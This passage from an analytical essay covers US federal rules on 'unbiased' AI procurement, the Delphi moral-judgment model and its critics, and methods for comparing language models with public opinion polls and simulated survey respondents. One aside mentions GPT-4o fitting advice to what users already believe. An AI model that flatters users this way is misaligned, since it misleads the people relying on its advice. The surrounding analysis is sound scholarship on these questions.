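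There is a good case for much of the order. A government that uses AI to answer questions needs correct answers, and it can set terms for what it buys without telling companies what to sell to everyone else. Gemini had shown that a large company could release a product with obvious historical errors. Users couldn't see what Google had done to produce the variety in Gemini's images, and the order lets vendors comply with part of the neutrality principle by disclosing information such as their system prompts. The order also cites as a problem a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for other races. (Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* carried a headline about a similar refusal by Gemini.) An official can easily test for this by changing only the race in a prompt and comparing the answers.

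The main objection is that neutrality also requires a choice of standard. The order classifies "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI, but manipulation can only be judged against a baseline. Suppose a developer finds that its generator shows too few female engineers and raises their share to match the workforce. The pictures then differ more from what the generator learned but are closer to the facts. The order does not settle whether this is manipulation or truth-seeking, so an official could call it either.

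The two principles can also conflict. The order treats "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI concepts that developers build into models. If a health official asks why the hospital software that Vallor and Xiang discuss ranked black patients too low, a truthful answer has to mention the unequal spending on black and white patients. People can disagree about whether to call this systemic racism, but a model that avoided the subject would be less truthful.

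Researchers use the word "unbiased" in ways that the order's supporters would reject. One of the questions that Wang and colleagues wrote is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the share of black or white Americans among management analysts, and the answer they mark as correct is black Americans. They acknowledge that this depends on values and that others may prefer different ones. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) presents both equal treatment and attention to historical disadvantage as ways of making models unbiased. The White House would presumably count the second as ideology. A vendor that has promised an unbiased model still needs to know who will be judging it. (Tests of political slant in chatbots face the same difficulty.)

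However, the objection has limits, because Gemini's images of soldiers were wrong by any standard that either side has proposed, and so was a refusal that depended on the race in the prompt. The choice of standard matters most for open prompts and disputed concepts, where the neutrality principle gives the least guidance.

### From the order to contracts

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), an agency that buys a language model must at least ask for the vendor's rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training and known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. It may also ask for the system prompt, the results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller made to the model. Agencies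 should use the guidance for image generators "where practicable". They had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

This kind of disclosure might have helped with Gemini, since a buyer who read an instruction to vary people's race could have tested it by requesting images of Vikings. But the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves, as Hickok (2026) objected, so a vendor can design its own bias test and decide what counts as passing.

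The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, had more trouble turning the principles into contract terms. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, banned partisan or ideological judgments but left out the order's exception for judgments that users request or can readily see. The draft also let the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" with benchmarks it did not have to reveal, so a vendor could have failed without learning what the government counted as neutral.

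GSA opened a revised draft for formal comment in June, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of it. The final clause, which took effect on October 19, drops the ban on ideological judgments and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). In effect, GSA kept most of the truth-seeking principle and cut most of the neutrality principle. This is sensible because an official can check an answer about the Founding Fathers against the historical record but has no comparable record for judging neutrality.

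Even after the cut, the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and that it could mean very different things to different people. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement, welcomed the changes as a sign of how unworkable the requirement had been, but said GSA could do only so much while the order remained in force.

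The Pentagon has kept closer to the order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on October 20, the day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates for enforcing both principles and told them that compliance was mandatory. Its staff may adapt the wording to each purchase. A company that sells the same model to the Army and a civilian agency may therefore have to promise the Army ideological neutrality but promise the civilian agency only reasonable efforts at accuracy.

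## Delphi's moral verdicts

Researchers can train a model on people's moral opinions, even though nobody can check a moral verdict against the historical record. A team at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and the University of Washington did this with Delphi, which they put online in October 2021. Visitors typed in a situation and got back a short verdict, such as "it's rude" for "ignoring a phone call from my friend". Delphi's makers said that it predicted people's moral judgments without endorsing them. Critics replied that a program that answers "it's wrong" is passing moral judgment, whatever its makers intend.

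### What Delphi learned from

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes the Commonsense Norm Bank, a training set of 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. It combines existing collections, and about 87 percent of it comes from one of them, Social Chemistry. The 104,000 situations in Social Chemistry came from the advice column Dear Abby, a set of short stories and two Reddit forums, including "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Paid online workers wrote rules of thumb about these situations, such as that it's rude to run the blender at 5am. The other collections added stories about moral and immoral behavior, simple cases that few people would dispute, and social media posts that workers had rated for offensiveness.

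The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many judgments people made. Social Chemistry contains about 292,000 rules, and the researchers multiplied them by adding context, turning statements into questions and reversing rules automatically. For example, "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" also became "It is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "No, it is kind". Only 137 workers took part in Social Chemistry, of whom 89 percent were white and 94 percent had spent at least ten years in the United States.

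Delphi began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, which researchers had already trained further on common-sense questions. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the Norm Bank to label new situations as good, neutral or bad and to give a short phrase with each label. It handled changes of context well. It rated "killing a bear" as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

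Delphi agreed with crowdworkers on 92.8 percent of examples it had not seen. The researchers showed each answer in a sample to three workers and counted it as correct if most of them found it plausible. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 82.8 percent after seeing 30 worked examples. On a stricter test, which required Delphi to pick the same one of the three labels as the original worker, it scored 80.4 percent, about twice what it would have scored by always choosing the most common label.

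Delphi therefore matched people's moral judgments fairly well in situations like those in its training data, but inconsistently elsewhere. It labeled practicing the drums okay at 12:15pm but rude at 12:30pm, and committing genocide okay "if it creates jobs". In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tested it on 16 descriptions of odd but harmless behavior, such as putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. People in an earlier study had rated such acts as hardly wrong, but Delphi labeled 11 of them wrong. Nobody can excuse these answers as a reflection of people's views, because people didn't hold those views.

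Fraser and colleagues also adapted standard psychological questionnaires for Delphi. Its answers ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, a pattern typical of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners. The workers probably fit that description too, although their politics are a guess based on other studies of the same online labor market. If the guess is right, Delphi matched the workers reasonably well, but they were a poor sample of Americans and an even poorer sample of humanity.

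### "It's wrong", according to whom?

An early version of the demo answered "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and a later version answered "It's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which 59 percent of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39 percent wanted it to be illegal. Neither answer indicated that people disagree, or whose opinion the software was predicting. The website warned people not to use the outputs as advice, but that warning didn't turn them into reports of people's opinions.

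Jiang and colleagues classify "people think abandoning babies is bad" as descriptive and "abandoning babies is bad" as prescriptive, which makes Delphi's answers prescriptive in form. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has recorded people's moral views in many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. The comparison would be fair if Delphi had presented its results as a survey does, with the country, the year and the share of people who chose each answer. The evidence supported wording that would be clumsy on a website: "Most of a group of mainly white American workers would probably call this rude."

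Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to what Delphi does, not only to how it is presented. Unlike a survey, which reports answers that people gave, Delphi produces verdicts on cases that nobody has judged. They argue that a moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be, so a system built to generate new judgments is normative whatever its makers call it.

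This goes too far as a claim about prediction in general. An anthropologist who knows a village well can predict what its people would say about a new case without agreeing with them, and a lawyer can predict a ruling she thinks unjust. But their listeners know they are hearing a prediction, whereas Delphi's users got a bare verdict. Talat and colleagues also point out that in the original paper, three of its authors marked the outputs they considered approximately correct. These included the verdict that pregnant women shouldn't drink coffee, on which medical opinion is divided. In a purely descriptive project, an output would be correct if it matched what the workers thought, regardless of the authors' own opinion.

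The workers who wrote the rules had no say in how Delphi would combine them to judge new cases, and could not object to the result. Talat and colleagues complain that the verdicts therefore seem to come from everybody while no one has to answer for them. The reasoning by which autocomplete suggestions counted as Google's own content would also make Delphi's builders responsible for its verdicts.

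Talat and colleagues also object to treating the average opinion as the right one. In 1907 the scientist Francis Galton reported that the average guess in a contest to judge an ox's weight was very close to the true weight. They reply that a moral question, unlike the weight of an ox, can't be settled by measurement. They note that in some parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against Roma, and that many Americans once accepted slavery. Such views change when people argue about them, and a model of existing opinion leaves no room for argument, which they call "populism without democracy".

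The last objection from Fraser and colleagues concerns disagreement. A description of moral opinion should include conflicting judgments, so a varied sample improves it, but a verdict has to choose one of them. They ask what a machine should do on learning that 70 percent of people think an action is right and 30 percent think it is wrong. The percentages alone don't determine the answer. In a large online survey about self-driving cars, most people preferred to run over an overweight person rather than an athlete, but hardly anyone would want a carmaker to act on that preference.

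Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers always start from judgments that conflict, much as scientists start from conflicting measurements, and that only the final principles have to be consistent. They are right about moral philosophy, but they concede that Delphi does not resolve its conflicts the way philosophers require. Their answer is therefore a better defense of collecting the judgments than of issuing verdicts from them.

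### Correcting the crowd with principles

The fullest reply came in 2025 in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues presented Delphi as a large-scale version of a method that John Rawls suggested in a 1951 article but never tried. Rawls proposed that philosophers gather many people's judgments about particular cases, look for principles that would account for them, and apply those principles to new cases. Jiang and colleagues argue that learning from examples suits machines better than following rules, because rules conflict in real life. For instance, lying to protect a loved one's feelings breaks one rule to keep another. They add that learning from examples leaves less room for the researchers' own values.

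Rawls, however, wanted judges who were reasonable, well informed and aware of their own biases, and he counted only judgments they had made after looking into the facts, with nothing to gain. The workers paid to write rules about Reddit posts may be sensible people, but nobody checked whether they met most of these conditions.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gave principles a larger part and called the new method reflective equilibrium. Suppose a woman believes that doctors should always do whatever saves the most lives, but also that a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others. The two beliefs conflict, so she has to change one, and she will probably limit the principle. On another occasion she may notice that her distaste for some group's way of life fits no principle she can defend, and give up the distaste. She keeps adjusting her principles and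 her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that this might only rearrange a person's prejudices. Rawls's defenders usually reply that the result must also fit what she knows about psychology, history and society, so a prejudice has more chances to conflict with something she knows.

Jiang and colleagues accept that a crowd can share a prejudice and that Delphi needs to be corrected using moral principles. That position is sensible, but it gives up part of the mirror defense. Once the makers correct Delphi, its output no longer just reflects the crowd, and they have to defend the principles they used.

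The researchers combined 38 rights from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as a sign of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of the statements overall, and with 6.1 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or social position. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2 percent. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have accurately described a world in which homeless people often can't exercise their rights.

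The researchers then tried two ways of adding principles to Delphi. For Delphi+, they picked about 78,000 questions that visitors had typed into the demo, many of them about race, gender and other identities. Crowdworkers corrected Delphi's answers, and the researchers added the corrections to the training data. Disagreement with the human rights statements fell from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. The researchers chose the questions out of concern for justice, but crowdworkers still supplied the answers.

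The second system, Delphi-Hybrid, used explicit rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". It worked in four steps:

1. The software reworded the situation and split it into parts.
2. It collected Delphi's verdicts on the whole, the rewordings and the parts, along with the verdicts that Gert's rules implied.
3. It marked every pair of verdicts that contradicted each other.
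4. It kept the largest set that avoided contradictions as far as possible, giving extra weight to Delphi's verdicts on the whole situation and its rewordings, and took a majority vote of what remained.

For "mass genocide for greater good", the fragment "achieve a greater good" was rated positive, but this conflicted with the verdicts on genocide and killing, and the final answer was negative. The hybrid was 3.7 percent more accurate than plain Delphi on difficult, morally charged questions from the demo and 2.0 percent less accurate on the Norm Bank.

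The rules made Delphi modestly better at predicting people's judgments. The correct answers to the difficult questions were the majority votes of five annotators, so the experiment could not show that the rules made Delphi's verdicts any more right than the annotators'. Gert's rules could also overturn a judgment, but no judgment could lead to a change in the rules. Rawls's method allows both, and Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi does not complete both halves of it.

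### Is moral opinion evidence of what is right?

Jiang and colleagues try to stay out of the debate over whether there are moral facts. If there are, they suggest, averaging many people's judgments may come close to them, just as averaging many guesses comes close to the number of marbles in a jar. If there are none, people still construct morality from such judgments. But how much a majority's opinion proves depends a good deal on whether moral facts exist.

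Moral realists think that some actions are wrong whatever anyone believes about them. On this view, people's opinions can be evidence of what is wrong, but they are good evidence only if those people are reliable. A realist need not accept Talat and colleagues' claim that comparing morality to the weight of an ox is a category mistake, because she thinks moral questions can have correct answers. But she has to admit that moral opinions can't be checked the way a guess about an ox's weight can be checked on a scale, so she can't easily find out how reliable people's opinions are.

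Cultural relativists hold that an action is right or wrong only by the standards of some society. This is a stronger claim than that societies disagree, which realists also accept. If a society's standards are what most of its members think, then the majority can't be mistaken, and a machine that perfectly predicted the society's opinions would also be a perfect moral guide for it. This view supports the mirror defense more than any other theory does, but it has the awkward implication that the first people in a slaveholding society to condemn slavery were wrong until enough others joined them. It also leaves unclear which society counts, since an American may belong to a church, a city and a generation that disagree about abortion. More careful relativists, such as David Wong, say that any adequate morality must serve certain purposes, such as helping people cooperate, which lets them criticize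 the majority's views.

Expressivists think "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing rather than describing a fact. A person can know that most people disapprove of something without disapproving of it herself, so for an expressivist a poll and a moral judgment are different kinds of thing. Delphi's verdicts look odd on this view because, if the program has no attitudes, "it's wrong" expresses nobody's disapproval, just as the Munich judges found that Google's AI summary expressed nobody's conviction. The most charitable reading is that the verdict is short for a report such as "most people think it's wrong". Expressivists themselves don't have to follow the majority. Simon Blackburn argues that they can consistently say slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, because in saying so they are condemning slavery whatever people think.

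Only the simplest kind of relativism lets us infer "it's wrong" directly from "most people think it's wrong". Other views need a further premise to bridge Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". For the realist, that premise is that most people's moral judgments are reliable.

### When a majority is reliable

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how reliable a majority is. His jury theorem assumes that a question has a right answer, that each judge has the same chance *p* of finding it, and that the judges' errors are independent of one another. With three judges who are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right if all three are (0.55³, or about 17 percent) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 41 percent), which makes about 57 percent in all. With 101 judges, the chance is

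Σ C(101, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 51 to *k* = 101,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of 101. At *p* = 0.55 this comes to about 84 percent, and with 1,001 judges it is above 99.9 percent. A large crowd of people who are each only slightly better than a coin can be almost infallible.

By the same theorem, a majority is less reliable than a single judge when the judges are worse than chance. If each judge is right only 45 percent of the time, a majority vote of 101 judges is right about 16 percent of the time, and a larger crowd does even worse. So anyone who uses the theorem to support majority opinion on a moral question first needs some reason, other than the votes themselves, to think that people are better than chance at that question.

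Shared prejudice causes a separate problem because it breaks the assumption that judges err independently. Suppose each judge is right 65 percent of the time on the three-quarters of questions where there is no common prejudice, but only 25 percent of the time on the remaining quarter, which concern a despised minority. Each judge's average is still 55 percent. But a majority of 101 judges is almost always right on the first kind of question and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right about 75 percent of the time, instead of the 84 percent expected if their judgments were independent. Adding more judges from the same society won't raise that figure. Almost all the mistakes fall on the minority, the group most in need of a fair verdict.

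Delphi's training data offered little chance to average several people's judgments of the same rule. Social Chemistry has 365,000 sets of labels for its 292,000 rules, so if every rule got at least one set, at least three-quarters of them got only one. Any averaging happened mostly as the model learned from many similar situations. The same 137 people produced most of the data, so their errors could easily have been correlated.

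Agreement is better evidence when the people who agree have little else in common. Jiang and colleagues cite studies that found shared moral ideas across dozens of societies. A rule that farmers, traders and nomads all arrived at is less likely to be one culture's quirk. This is not proof, because some prejudices, such as those against women, have also been widespread.

### Grading models by agreement

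Researchers still mostly judge language models' morals by whether the models agree with people. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with reference answers, often from crowdworkers or experts. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. Jiang and colleagues' 2025 paper follows the usual approach, treating GPT-4's lower agreement with the Norm Bank, 79.5 percent, as a sign of limited moral sense. A model that disagreed with the crowdworkers because it lacked one of their prejudices would also score lower.

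Snoswell and colleagues think that outside extreme cases there is usually no single correct answer to grade against, since reasonable people disagree. They add that combining people's judgments can produce nonsense even when each person is consistent. Suppose three judges agree that a doctor should break a patient's confidence only if someone is at serious risk and a warning would help.

| | Is there a serious risk? | Would a warning help? | Should the doctor tell? |
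|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both conditions for telling but still votes against telling. A model trained to match the majority on every question would therefore learn to give contradictory answers.

Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, whether it can give good reasons for them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are understandable. These criteria better describe what people want from an adviser. They still require a moral standard, because someone has to decide which verdicts are unacceptable. They are also harder to test, because a model can produce a good argument that had nothing to do with how it reached its verdict, and none of the 69 papers checked for this.

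Even a perfect record of human judgments might be the wrong thing for a machine to copy, because people may not want machines to follow the norms they apply to one another. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) told 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train with four miners aboard. Someone at the switch could save them by diverting the train, which would kill one other miner. Each participant read one of four versions of the story.

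| Whose action people judged | Permissible to divert | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot to divert | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly, but they became stricter once the story mentioned the engineers. The differences are not large, some are only borderline significant, and they all come from a single artificial story. Earlier studies that Chen and Xie summarize did find differences in how people judge humans and machines. In one, people were more likely to want fairness put ahead of total welfare when an AI system, rather than a person, was sharing out scarce resources.

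Delphi's workers had mostly judged what people do, such as ignoring a friend's call or skipping work. Anyone who used its verdicts to steer a robot would have to assume that the same norms apply to robots and to the engineers who program them. Chen and Xie's results also suggest why the mirror defense can be persuasive. The defense describes a system's behavior without mentioning its designers, and people in the experiment were more lenient when the story left the designers out.

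## Language models and public opinion polls

Delphi's makers compared it to a survey, but it gave verdicts instead of percentages. Other researchers have made the comparison more carefully by putting real poll questions to language models and comparing the distribution of their answers with that of people's answers. If the distributions match, the model is calibrated to public opinion. That would seem to give the mirror defense a measured match with a known population, which it usually lacks.

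### A public split 60 to 40

Suppose that 60 percent of the public would answer yes to a question about some policy and 40 percent would answer no. A simple measure of how far a model is from the public is the total variation distance,

½ Σ |*mᵢ* − *pᵢ*|,

where *mᵢ* is the share of the model's answers that go to option *i* and *pᵢ* is the public's share. A model that answers yes to everyone is ½ (|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|) = 0.4 away from the public. A model that answers yes to 60 percent of its users and no to the rest has a distance of 0, so it is perfectly calibrated. But each of those users gets a single view, with no sign that other people got the opposite one. Two friends who ask the same question will get conflicting answers 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A model could instead tell every user that about 60 percent of people say yes and 40 percent say no.

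*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) names three ways a model can fairly represent disagreement. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer in a single response (the name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time). A steerably pluralistic model takes on a particular perspective, such as that of a Catholic or a utilitarian, when the user asks for it.

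| The model's answer | Distance from the public | What one user learns | Kind of pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, to everyone | 0.4 | The majority's view | None |
| Yes to 60% of users, no to 40% | 0 | One view, picked by chance | Distributional |
| "About 60% say yes and 40% say no" | Does not apply | How opinion divides | Overton, with the shares added |

A model calibrated to public opinion does reflect the public, but only someone who collects thousands of its answers can see this. Complaints about AI systems are usually about one answer to one user, and calibration is no defense against such complaints. For an individual user, an answer reflects the public only if it states how opinion is split.

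Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge problems with each kind. A calibrated model gives harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and its developer has to choose a population to match, which is hard for a product like ChatGPT that people use worldwide. An Overton-pluralistic answer can make a fringe view look as respectable as a common one, so they suggest stating how much support each view has. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers should specify both how a model should respond to disagreement and whose judgments it should match. A company that says its model "reflects people's views" hasn't specified either one.

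### The first polls of language models

The best-known early study is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They recorded the probability that each model gave to the letters A, B, C and so on, instead of collecting thousands of answers. They compared these probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats and people over 65.

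Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many steps along the scale a model's answers would have to move to match the public's. They chose it over total variation distance, which ignores the order of the options. If everybody answers "a great deal" on a four-option scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and a model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away, yet both have a total variation distance of 1. Santurkar and colleagues divided the Wasserstein distance by its largest possible value and subtracted the result from 1, so the two models would score 0.67 and 0.

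By this measure, all 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the models. Most of the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. The models trained only on internet text came closest to people with moderate views and lower incomes. OpenAI's fine-tuned models came closest to liberal, educated and well-off people, who resembled the workers OpenAI said it had hired to rate answers. AI21's fine-tuned model showed no such shift.

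Fine-tuning moved OpenAI's model away from both very liberal and very conservative Americans, but it leaned left because it moved about twice as far from the conservatives. The original davinci, which was not fine-tuned, scored 0.768 with very liberal Americans and 0.772 with very conservative ones, while the fine-tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.711 and 0.661. The fine-tuned model typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option, including more than 99 percent on approving of Joe Biden. Real liberals disagree with one another much more. A researcher who compared only the most common answers would have concluded that the model represented Democrats very well.

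In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues did the same for other countries, using 2,556 questions from international surveys and a model made by Anthropic, where they worked. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans and 83.08 percent of Russians chose the economy.

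Translating the questions into Russian did not bring the model's answers closer to those of Russians. Asking the model how a Russian would respond did bring them closer, but it also produced stereotypes. About 31 percent of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, while the model, answering as a Russian, gave that option a probability of 73.9 percent. It presented a minority opinion as the typical Russian one, the same kind of error as the exaggerated stereotypes about occupations.

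Santurkar and colleagues described their questions as a probe and warned developers not to optimize for them blindly, since a model that matched the public's answers perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), both sets of questions have since become widely used benchmarks for how closely a model's answers match a population's.

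### How ignorance can look like a match

These results depend on whether the probability a model gives to a letter is evidence of an opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested 43 models on 25 questions from a US census survey, about matters such as sex, income and health insurance. All the models favored the answer labeled A, regardless of its content, and the smaller ones did so strongly. When the researchers put the options in every possible order and averaged the results, most models split almost evenly between the options on every question. Real answers vary widely from question to question. About half of Americans are women, for example, but few have given birth in the past year.

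A model that splits its answers evenly will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. If one group splits 55 to 45 and another splits 80 to 20, a model that splits 50 to 50 is 0.05 away from the first group and 0.3 away from the second, although its answers reflect nothing about either group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this effect explained much of the apparent match between models and particular groups in both opinion surveys and the census.

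The same arithmetic makes calibration a strange measure of knowledge. On the 60–40 question, the coin-flipping model is 0.1 away from the public, while a model that always gives the majority's answer is 0.4 away, even though it correctly identifies the larger side. Always giving the majority's answer comes closer than flipping a coin only when the majority exceeds 75 percent.

Santurkar and colleagues had also changed the order of the options and reported that their main findings held. The objection therefore most weakens claims based on small differences between groups and claims about models with no fine-tuning, whose answers were spread most evenly across the options.

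It also affects the evidence on fine-tuning. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after fine-tuning, measuring the distance between the models' distribution of answers and the public's, where 0 means they match. The distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. GPT-3 barely changed on the same questions. They suggest that predicting text rewards a model for learning how often people give each answer, while learning from ratings does not. That is plausible, but some of the untuned models' closeness to the public may have come from choosing answers nearly at random.

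These models date from 2023 and early 2024. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the comparison on the leading commercial models because their makers generally offer only the fine-tuned versions.

### Simulated respondents

Some researchers want models to match particular groups so that they can try out a survey without paying respondents. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) argued that a language model contains many biases instead of one, and that a suitable prompt can bring out the biases of a given group. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately a model reproduces the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in different groups.

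Their method, silicon sampling, starts with the participants in a real survey. For each one, the researchers wrote a short first-person description giving the person's race, sex, age, income and politics, and had GPT-3 continue it with an answer. This is meant to correct for the lopsidedness of internet text. The overall share of people who hold a view *V* is

*P*(*V*) = Σ *P*(*V* | *B*) *P*(*B*),

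summed over all backgrounds *B*. Suppose that 70 percent of young people and 30 percent of old people support a policy, and that young people wrote 80 percent of the training text. A model that simply reproduced the text would put support at 62 percent (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30). If the electorate is half young and half old, the true figure is 50 percent. Silicon sampling takes *P*(*B*) from a representative survey and only *P*(*V* | *B*) from the model, so it gives the right answer if the model is right about each group.

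In one test, GPT-3 and real Americans each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Other people then guessed who had written the lists. They thought a human had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found serious problems despite this kind of resemblance. They had ChatGPT imitate 7,530 participants in an American election survey, 30 times each, and rate their feelings toward various groups from 0 to 100. The averages were close to the real ones, but the answers varied too little. The researchers also estimated how ratings depended on traits such as age and education. In 48 percent of cases, the estimate differed significantly from the one based on real people, and in 32 percent of those, or about 15 percent of all cases, it had the opposite sign. The same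 prompt also gave different results in April and July 2023 because OpenAI had changed the model.

Newer models have not solved this. The polling company Verasight (2025) tested the method in a white paper, and FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes its results. Models missed the real figures for approval of Donald Trump and for voting intentions by 4 to 23 percentage points. Even the best model almost never answered "don't know", while about 3 percent of people did. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but academic researchers have reached similar results. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large American election survey. They found that the models were weak on subgroups, which are supposed to be the method's strength, and very sensitive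 to the wording of the prompt. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still differed meaningfully from human ones.

The method works better for some purposes than for others. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a test by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive on 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products. Their software had a model write its reaction in words, then converted the words into a rating. The ratings ranked the products about 90 percent as reliably as repeating the human survey would have. In a test on European social attitudes, the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages was only 0.52, even when the prompt named the country.

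Analysts also make many decisions in silicon sampling. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of them: which model to use, what temperature to set, how much detail to give about each person, and how to present the rating scales. An analyst who tries several combinations and keeps the one that fits a known survey cannot be sure it will fit the next one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues now stress validation themselves in *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence* (2025).

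A simulated person also can't refuse to take part or object to a question. In Kapania, Agnew and colleagues' *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), researchers who conduct interviews raised this point after trying simulated interviewees whose stories had at first seemed surprisingly familiar. A pollster who publishes simulated answers as the opinion of disabled Americans, for example, is speaking for people who had no chance to disagree.

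### When a model should match opinion

A model used to predict a survey should match the public's answers, including the prejudiced ones. If a campaign wants to know how many voters would reject a Muslim candidate, a model that understates the number doesn't help. The mirror defense works well here if the model's answers do match the public's, because the user asked for a report of public opinion and will read the output as one.

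When a model describes a debate, it should state the main positions, the reasons for them and roughly how many people hold each. Giving every side equal space would mislead if one side has 5 percent support. The shares have to come from polls, and the answer should give each poll's country and date. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train even a small model to include several perspectives in one answer.

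Matching public opinion is wrong for a factual question that the public gets wrong. Americans have often told pollsters that national crime rose over the past year when it had in fact fallen. A model calibrated to those polls would give most users the wrong answer, and the company could truthfully say that it reflected public opinion. Sorensen and colleagues' definitions don't quite rule this out. They count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people would agree with it, and as reasonable if large parts of the population would agree, so a popular mistake could count as either. Developers need to put the evidence first and use popularity only where the evidence doesn't settle the question. A user who asks what people *believe* about crime should still get the poll results.

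Advice about a contested value is harder. Suppose a woman asks whether she should move her father, who has dementia, into a nursing home against his wishes, and that people split 60 to 40 on such cases. A calibrated model would in effect draw lots for her, with a 40 percent chance of telling her not to. Always giving the majority's answer would at least be consistent, but it assumes that the majority is probably right, which the debate over Delphi showed to be a large assumption. She would be better served by the considerations on each side and by questions about her father's safety and her own health. (Fitting the advice to what she already believes has its own dangers, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o.)

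Opinion can still matter to advice when the outcome depends on how other people will react. If someone asks whether wedding guests will mind a cash bar, a survey of the guests would be a better guide than a moral argument.

### Even-handed about whom?

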